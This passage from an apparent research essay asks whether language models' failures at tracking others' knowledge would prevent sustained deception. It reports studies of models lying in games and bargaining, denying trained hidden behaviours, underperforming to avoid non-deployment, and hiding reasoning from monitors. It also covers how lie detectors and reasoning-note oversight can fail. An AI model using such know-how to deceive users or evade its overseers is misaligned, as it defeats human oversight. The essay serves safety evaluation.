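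Reasoning models have thus erred in both directions, treating ToMi's characters as knowing less than they did and Eve as knowing more than she did. I think the evidence suggests that models use their notes to elaborate whatever view of the situation they start with.

A ToMi story looks like a familiar false-belief puzzle, so the models use their notes to work out what the character missed. They start from the keywords in Decrypto because it doesn't look like that kind of puzzle.

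### Training small models on theory-of-mind tests

In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used 3,200 questions to train five small Qwen models, rewarding right answers about beliefs as developers do for mathematics. Scores rose steeply. A model with 0.5 billion parameters went from 24 to 86 percent on questions about chains of four beliefs, which the training had left out.

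In their notes, the models with 7 billion parameters kept explicit records of who had seen what. When Lu and colleagues gave one such model's notes to GPT-4o-mini, with the conclusion removed, GPT-4o-mini did better than the much larger DeepSeek-V3. The smaller models' notes shrank until they contained almost nothing. The 1.5-billion model shortened its replies by 88 percent while its Hi-ToM score rose from 41 to 79. Training the models to reproduce the right answers without notes worked about as well or better. A high score on these tests therefore does not show that a model is tracking beliefs step by step.

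Sarangi and Salam (2025) tested whether such gains carry over to other tests (*Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*). Training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on FANToM's two-answer questions raised its score on them from 27 to 91.5 percent. The model did not improve on FANToM's list questions, which draw on the same kind of conversation. On OpenToM, a set of stories not used in any of the training, seven differently trained versions scored between 56.9 and 61.8 percent, compared with 59.2 percent for the untrained model.

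Their results on Hi-ToM suggest what the model had learned instead. The table gives the percentage of correct answers by number of beliefs in the chain.

| Training | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8 | 48.3 | 29.2 | 34.2 |
| Chains of one to three | 73.3 | 77.5 | 86.7 | 94.2 |
| Chains of four only | 35.0 | 52.5 | 73.3 | 85.8 |

Longer chains should be harder, and they were for the model before training. After training, it did best on the longest chains, and training on those alone nearly halved its score on the simplest question. Sarangi and Salam conclude that the model had learned patterns in how a program generates the stories. Such a shortcut is plausible because You et al. found that few of Hi-ToM's longest questions need a separate event for each person.

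Lu and colleagues did see gains on ToMi, which they had not trained on, but its stories also involve people moving objects between containers. Both studies used small models and at most a few thousand questions, so they provide little evidence of what a large company could achieve with varied material.

### If the separation depends on notes

A model that needs written reasoning to keep its knowledge separate from an observer's will leak when it has to answer quickly. Companies have reason to limit reasoning in games and voice calls because it takes time and money. A leak rate measured at high effort may therefore be far lower than the same model's rate in use, as Sonnet's results show. Evaluators should test a model at every effort level users can choose, and at each level count both leaks and cases where it wrongly treats the observer as ignorant.

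In conversations with many turns, only some models can take their earlier notes back as input, according to de Haan and colleagues. The others have to work out again, at each message, what the observer has learned. It is as if Ruth had to reconstruct from memory, before every conversation with Colin, what she had told him and what he had since heard.

Notes also leave a record that an overseer can read. GPT-5-Chat wrote in its reasoning that C knew the truth and that a lie might make the other team lose a point, so anyone reading it would have expected the deception. This helps the overseer most when the model cannot deceive well without notes.

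Several things weaken this safeguard. Companies often show only a summary of the notes, and de Haan and colleagues found that GPT-5's summaries left out most of its reasoning, while Claude's remained useful. Notes can also leave out what led to an answer, as happened in the forecasting tests. Training may also remove the need for notes. Lu and colleagues' smaller models learned to answer belief questions correctly while writing almost nothing, though they may only have learned shortcuts. An evaluator can check whether a new release still needs notes by running it with them switched off. If it still tracks what the observer knows, an overseer can no longer count on the notes to show that reasoning.

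## Judging whether these failures would stop a model from sustaining a false impression

If a language model tried to keep a person believing something false for weeks, as Ruth tries to do with Colin, the failures in the previous sections might give it away. It might mention a fact it meant to hide, overestimate what the person already knew, or repeat a story the person had stopped believing. Frequent slips would act as a safeguard by exposing the model, but slips that were rare or went unnoticed would offer little protection.

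### How small slips add up

Let *q* be the chance that a reply contains a leak and that the observer notices it. Suppose that *q* is the same for every reply, that one slip makes another neither more nor less likely, and that a single noticed leak ends the deception. The chance of getting through *n* replies is then

(1 − *q*)ⁿ.

| Chance of a noticed leak per reply | Survives 50 replies | Survives 200 | Survives 1,000 |
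|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 36% | 2% | almost never |
| 0.2% | 90% | 67% | 14% |
| 0.02% | 99% | 96% | 82% |

If observers noticed a leak in 0.2 percent of its replies, a deceptive model would usually go undetected through one long conversation but probably not through 1,000 replies. To have a 90 percent chance of going undetected that long, it would need to keep noticed leaks to about one reply in 9,500.

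The rate *q* is the fraction of replies in which the model leaks multiplied by the fraction of leaks the observer notices. If a model leaked in a tenth of its replies and the observer noticed one leak in fifty, *q* would be 0.2 percent.

Changing the three simplifying assumptions can change the answer a lot. Some deceptions are easier than others. If half of them carried no risk and the other half carried a 4 percent risk per reply, the average risk would still be 2 percent, but 56 percent of deceptions would survive 50 replies instead of 36 percent. An observer may also ignore the first oddity. If exposing the deceiver took two noticed leaks, a 2 percent risk per reply would leave a 74 percent chance of surviving 50 replies. However, one oddity can also make an observer look harder. Colin may reread Ruth's old emails, which still contain every earlier slip, and ask sharper questions. The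 formula would then overestimate the deceiver's chance of survival.

The leak rates in Zhang's role-play scenes often exceeded 50 points, but they are not estimates of *q*. Zhang steered every conversation towards the secret and counted every mention of the hidden object or place, even if a listener would not have found it odd. The models also had no reason to deceive anyone. The rates of 2 and 0.2 percent are therefore only illustrations.

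### Why the barrier might hold

A deceiver also has to judge what the observer can check. If Ruth says that the receptionist signed for the file, Colin can ask to see the signature. The models' mistakes about other people's knowledge suggest that they would misjudge what an observer can check. In the Decrypto word game, models nearly always expected an eavesdropper to crack a code that she cracked about half the time. In Ackerman's game, models that had to answer at once did not account for events they had missed.

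A deceiver also has to remember its story, and a language model may have nowhere to store it. Shkolnikov told two open models to secretly choose one of ten options and reply only "DONE". When asked later which option they had chosen, they gave answers spread across all ten. They had made no choice, because their input was the same in every run. When the input named the secret option, the models assigned it about 99.9 percent probability. So a model can keep a secret that is in its input, but a false story it has only "decided on" does not exist until the model writes it somewhere it can read later.

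Lies may also be less stable than honest answers. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) asked models to recommend either an honest or a deceptive course in difficult situations, then reran the question, reworded it, or added noise to the model's internal activity. Deceptive answers flipped far more often than honest ones, so an observer might detect a lie by asking the same question twice in different words. However, these were one-off dilemmas, and a model with an earlier lie in its input could keep its later answers consistent with that lie.

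These weaknesses matter most for a model that has to deceive people in many contexts. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) argue that the most dangerous kinds of misbehaviour may require a model to know its own hidden goal in many different contexts, so that it can follow one coherent strategy without getting caught. Such a model would have to track every observer, tell them all compatible stories and avoid leaks in all the conversations at once, whereas Ruth has to keep track of only Colin and Mrs Dunn.

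### Why it might not

People have the curse of knowledge too, but they still lie successfully. Children start to sustain lies while their understanding of other minds is still patchy. A weakness that lowers average scores need not ruin a particular lie, especially if the liar can choose what to lie about.

Many deceptions also demand much less than Ruth's. To deceive by omission, a model only has to leave something out, and nobody may ever ask about it. A model that stays close to the truth also has less to keep consistent. Shi and colleagues point out that true but misleading statements get past simple fact-checking, so a system that deceives strategically may favour them.

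Observers miss a lot. Holtzman and West's guesser knew there was a secret, but without a list of candidate words it found the secret in only about a fifth of the trials. A user who suspects nothing would do worse. A model might therefore fool its users but not its developers, who have long records to search.

The leaks vary between models and can be reduced. Five of the six proprietary models in Zhang's study rarely leaked, and extra reasoning nearly stopped the leaks in the sixth. Software that removed hidden facts from the input stopped the leaks completely. A person who set up a model to mislead others could use such a filter, but a model deceiving its own developers would not normally control its input.

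The objection about omission most weakens the case that these failures would prevent sustained deception, because it applies even to a model that has scored poorly on every test so far. A model that has to answer hundreds of questions about the secret could still give it away, because the chance of a slip grows with each reply.

### Ability and inclination

Experiments in which models actually deceive someone give more direct evidence, but they measure two different things. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes what a system can do from what it tends to do. A model may lie well on request but never lie unasked, or it may try to mislead people and do it badly. Only evidence about ability bears on whether these failures would stop a model from sustaining a false impression.

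In Ackerman's game, a model can give up half a point to mislead C, an opponent who would otherwise answer correctly. If *b* is the chance that C believes the lie, lying loses the model's team 0.5 + (1 − *b*) points on average relative to the other side, while passing loses it 1. Lying is better only if *b* is above one half.

Even with a list of what each player believed, the seven more capable models that had to answer at once scored only 28.6 percent for well-judged lies, and the seven weakest scored 9.8 percent. Since the list included C's beliefs, the remaining errors came from choosing what to say. Some of these may not reflect a lack of skill, because C has good reason to distrust an opponent, and a model that passed because it doubted its lie would work received no credit.

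Models that could write notes lied more skilfully, but they also lied more often, including when lying gained them nothing, so notes affected their inclination to lie as well as their ability. The newest models judge other players' knowledge better than their predecessors did, so their lower rate of lying probably reflects inclination too.

Shkolnikov tested whether a model's preference for hiding something depends on what the listener knows. A trading program called Alpha receives a tip about a merger, trades on it, and then must tell its manager, Amy, whether it had received non-public information. In one version, Amy already knows about the tip. On average, Gemma 4 26B favoured concealment 33 percentage points more when she did not know, and Qwen 3.6 27B favoured it 13 points more. The differences depended heavily on wording. They were 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen when the question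 was phrased positively, but 8 and 1 when it was phrased negatively.

This is evidence that a model can take account of an observer's knowledge when deciding whether to conceal something. But the prompt stated what Amy knew, and the model only had to answer yes or no. Shkolnikov also compared a prompt that gave Alpha a reason to conceal the tip with one that also told it how to do so, by presenting the trade as the result of public analysis. The second prompt raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. A motive alone had much less effect than a ready-made plan, at least in these mid-sized models.

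### Bargaining over a bag of rice

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) studies bargaining in which a deceiver stands to gain money. Two agents negotiate over a cheap product such as rice or soap, for up to six rounds of messages and price offers. The seller has a lowest acceptable price and the buyer a highest one, and any price between these limits benefits both. In some games one agent knows both limits and the other knows only its own. Economic theory predicts that the informed agent will take most of the gain.

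The researchers ran 320 games with each of five models and had GPT-5.2 rate the informed agent's honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even at its own expense). A score of 2 meant withholding information without misleading. The informed agents averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, close to "misleading but technically true". In one game, a seller whose limit was $1.29 offered $1.95 as a fair price. The uninformed agents were slightly too trusting.

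Yet the informed agents got only 28 to 42 percent of the gain, compared with 43 to 56 percent when both sides knew everything. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that these agents moved towards their uninformed opponents' extreme opening offers. The informed agents were inclined to deceive, but their misleading claims did not move the price. Among these experiments, this is the strongest evidence that such failures would stop a model from sustaining a false impression, although the problem may be haggling and have little to do with tracking what the other side knows.

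Training removed much of it when researchers rewarded a small model, Qwen3-8B, for the profit it made. As a buyer, the model moved the price in its favour by 45 percent of the available gain, and as a seller by up to 47 percent. In one version, the average price was higher than the buyer's limit, so buyers lost money by trading. The trained models' honesty ratings also fell, by 0.35 for the buyer and up to 0.72 for the seller, although the researchers did not reward deception. When one model learned both roles together, its offers became tougher but its messages stayed bland, so a model can become a better bargainer without learning to lie better.

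Other studies have found the same drift. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents that adapted only to win settled on highly deceptive strategies, which also worked in new competitive settings. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) measures how often a model lies separately from how often its lies succeed. Training for successful deception made some lies more effective without clearly making them more frequent, so counting only lies would have missed the change. The study used little training data and two runs, so its results don't rule out that other training would also increase lying.

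### Deceiving on request and unasked

Pham (2025), in *Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions*, used the same two games to measure both how well four models from 2024 and 2025 could scheme and how inclined they were to do so. In one, a consultant advises a tourist who wants an authentic restaurant, but a commercial restaurant pays the consultant a 20 percent commission. In the other, an AI system that knows it is unsafe faces an evaluator who decides whether to deploy it.

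Most of the models succeeded nearly every time when instructed to deceive. Without that instruction, some rarely misled the tourist, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in up to 85 percent of games. All four deceived the evaluator in every game, and three convinced it every time. The evaluator results are weaker evidence of an inclination to deceive than they seem, because the prompt told the model that it was misaligned and listed the rewards for each outcome. The success rates also depend on the models being deceived, which were two older ones, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. A human expert with access to the system's records would be harder to fool.

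In *Trilemma* (2026), agents acting for employees had to reconcile honesty, confidentiality and getting a task done. Of 100 agents, 30 made false claims and 34 misdirected people without stating a falsehood. Adding a sentence that asked for honesty changed these counts little, to 28 and 38. In 20 cases from the main experiment, an agent acknowledged in its reasoning that a claim was false before making it. In 18 of these the agent reasoned away its doubts, and in 12 it ended up treating the claim as true.

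An agent that has come to believe its own false story is no longer hiding anything it could accidentally reveal. But it may be badly prepared when someone checks the facts, because it has stopped keeping track of them.

### Models trained to lie

Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to have a hidden behaviour and to deny it. They started from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen and used about 2,000 invented questions for each model. A fourteenth model did not lie consistently enough to be useful. Training can therefore produce reliable denials with fairly little data, at least in a model that writes the truth in its notes, as these did.

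One model believed that every user was a woman. When a user asked for a French translation of a sentence about going to the bakery, it used the feminine forms that French requires for a female speaker. When asked whether it thought the user was male or female, it replied that it had no information. This answer hid the belief, but the translation revealed it, though a woman reading the translation would probably see only correct French.

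The researchers also tested four lie detectors, scoring them by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Guessing scores 0.5. On ordinary models instructed to lie, the detectors typically scored between 0.81 and 0.85. On models trained to lie, the three that relied on internal activity or answer probabilities fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. The fourth, a model that read the notes, scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had chosen lies that were visible in the notes. Across 31 open models instructed to lie, all four detectors did better on more capable models. The results for trained lies are more worrying because a developer would want to detect those.

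Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers have much the same trouble establishing what a model believes and intends whether or not they have trained it to deceive. In one of their examples, a user told Google's Gemma 3 27B that a correct answer to a question about viruses would help to build a weapon, and asked for only a single letter. The model often gave a wrong letter and then told the user that this was a deliberate attempt to disrupt the plan.

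Gemma may have intended to deceive but been unable to leave out a disclaimer. Or it may never have intended to deceive, and gave a wrong letter because the instructions allowed nothing else. Smith and colleagues think the second explanation is more likely but can't exclude the first, and they say that larger models might be able to stay silent.

Role-play raises the same difficulty. In a test from another group, the model plays a Secret Service agent guarding a secure facility, and the president asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach but described its own ramrod posture and the calm mask of its face, as a novelist would. It was probably writing fiction. In such a scene, a model may lie badly because it isn't trying to fool anyone, or lie well only because it is good at writing dialogue.

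### Making a model treat others like itself

Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, tried to reduce deception by weakening the separation between a model's own knowledge and an observer's. In their main scenario, a burglar asks the model which room holds an expensive object that the model also wants to steal. The model counts as deceptive if it names the other room.

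The researchers wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in whom they were about. In one, the model wants to steal the object and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, Bob wants to steal it and the model has to suggest a room to Bob. They recorded the model's internal activity at one layer for both sentences and trained the model to reduce

*D* = average of (**a**_self − **a**_other)²,

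where **a**_self and **a**_other are the two lists of numbers. A model with a small *D* processes advice to Bob much as it processes advice to itself.

| Model | Deceives Bob, before | Told to be honest | After training | Says where Bob thinks an object is, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 100% | 9.4% | 100% |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% | 100% | 2.7% | 95.2% |

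The last column suggests that the models can still represent Bob's view. But direct questions about beliefs are the easiest kind, and a model can answer them correctly but fail to use the answer. The training may have reduced the inclination to deceive, or it may have induced a curse of knowledge, so that the model tells Bob the room it would choose itself. Ordering the trained model to mislead Bob would help distinguish these explanations. If it still named the right room, it would have lost some ability to deceive.

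In a new scene about a treasure hunt, the effect carried over to the two larger models, which stopped deceiving Bob entirely. It did not carry over to Mistral, which still deceived him 99.7 percent of the time. All three models are old and the scenes are short, but this is still some of the most direct evidence that the separation between self and other matters for deception, because weakening it changed what the models did.

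### What the experiments leave untested

Ruth had to know what Colin had seen, infer what he believed, say things that fit those beliefs, hold back what didn't, and keep all of this up to date. The table matches these five demands, numbered in that order, to the experiments on deception.

| Experiment | Demands tested | Length of the deception | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ackerman's lies to opponents | 1 to 4 | One message | Both, with the list of beliefs as a check on ability |
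| Shkolnikov's insider trade | 4, with Amy's knowledge given | One yes/no answer | Inclination |
| Miceli-Barone and colleagues' bargaining | 3 and 4 | Up to six rounds | Inclination in the messages, ability in the prices |
| Pham's two games | 3 and 4 | A short conversation | Ability with an order to deceive, inclination without |
| *Trilemma*'s office agents | 3 and 4 | Messages during one task | Mostly inclination |
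| Cooney and colleagues' trained denials | 4 | One answer | Ability after training |
| Carauleanu and colleagues' burglar | 3 and 4, with Bob's ignorance given | One choice | Inclination, perhaps also ability |

None of them puts much weight on the fifth demand, updating the story when the observer learns something new, even though the case for a barrier depends most on it. A model can meet the fourth demand by repeating the same denial to everyone.

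Smith and colleagues suggest a way to tell a fixed habit from a real attempt to mislead. A dog that whines at the door to get into the garden may only have learned that whining opens the door. If the owner becomes clearly sceptical and the dog carries on in the same way, it probably isn't tracking what the owner believes. An evaluator could test a model the same way by letting the observer find contrary evidence halfway through the test. *LH-Deception* (2025) provides a suitable setting. One model does a long series of tasks for another that supervises it, and earlier work constrains later work, so a false report on the third task can cause trouble on the tenth.

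### What an argument from inability would need

To argue that a model is safe in some respect because it could not keep up a deception, a developer would need more than low scores on the tests in this section. The developer would have to show that the model fails even when it is trying and has every reasonable help, against an observer like the one it would face in use.

An argument that a model is unable to sustain a false impression should be tested on the prompt that produces the fewest leaks, whereas an evaluator who wants to know whether a model will leak a customer's secret should worry about the prompt that produces the most. Gemma-4-31B leaked everything in one layout of Zhang's scenes and nothing in another, so it had the ability to keep a character's knowledge separate. A model that happened to encounter the second layout, or wrote its own notes in a similar form, could use that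 ability. The evaluator therefore has to search for formats in which the model does well, changing several features of the format at once.

The model also needs full reasoning effort and enough room to finish its notes. Claude Sonnet 5.5 appeared to leak foreign speech at low effort, but it rarely did at high effort. If the developer's argument rests on limiting the model's notes, it holds only where that limit applies. The claim that overseers would spot the deception in the notes is a separate argument about detection, and researchers have found that training a model under such monitoring can lead it to reveal less in its notes.

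Training for the task is the most demanding requirement. Prompting can't show what a model could do after training, which turned Qwen3-8B from a weak bargainer into one that made some buyers lose money. The evaluator should reward the model for keeping an observer wrong over many turns and see how far it improves. Training also helps with models that fail on purpose. Summerfield and colleagues describe a test in which a model did worse after learning that its developers would not deploy it if it got more than half the answers right. A model with a reason to look harmless could do the same on a test of deception, and rewarding success gives it less reason to. If training does not raise the score, that is much better evidence of a limit than an untrained model's failure, though a different training method might still succeed.

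The evaluator also has to repeat the test many times. If a model fails to sustain a deception in every one of 300 independent attempts, its true success rate is probably below 1 percent, which still allows up to ten successes in a thousand attempts. That might be enough for someone running a fraud with many victims, but a scheme that collapses if anyone finds out would fail, because the other 990 attempts would expose it. Repetition also guards against reading too much into a single false answer. In Shkolnikov's experiments, random choice between words sometimes produced a false answer when the model had favoured the true one.

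Summerfield and colleagues' main warning comes from the attempts to teach language to apes in the 1960s and 1970s. Researchers collected impressive anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" at a swan, without asking what else could explain them. The excitement collapsed after Herbert Terrace went through the recordings of his own chimpanzee and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs. Summerfield and colleagues use the story to criticise strong claims that AI systems already scheme, but they also say that current methods can't support strong claims in the other direction. By the same standard, anecdotes about models revealing a secret are weak evidence that models can't keep one.

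Anyone arguing that a model can't sustain a false impression therefore has to state beforehand which requirement they expect it to fail, and test other explanations for the failure. The model may have been reluctant to deceive, taken the scene for fiction, or misread the rules, or the observer may have had an unrealistically good view of the facts. The evaluator can test for reluctance by ordering the model to deceive, and for misread rules by asking the model about them and giving it the observer's beliefs, as Ackerman did. If the model fails to update, the evaluator can tell it what the observer has just learned and see whether its story improves. If it does, the model lacked information that someone or something else might supply in real use.
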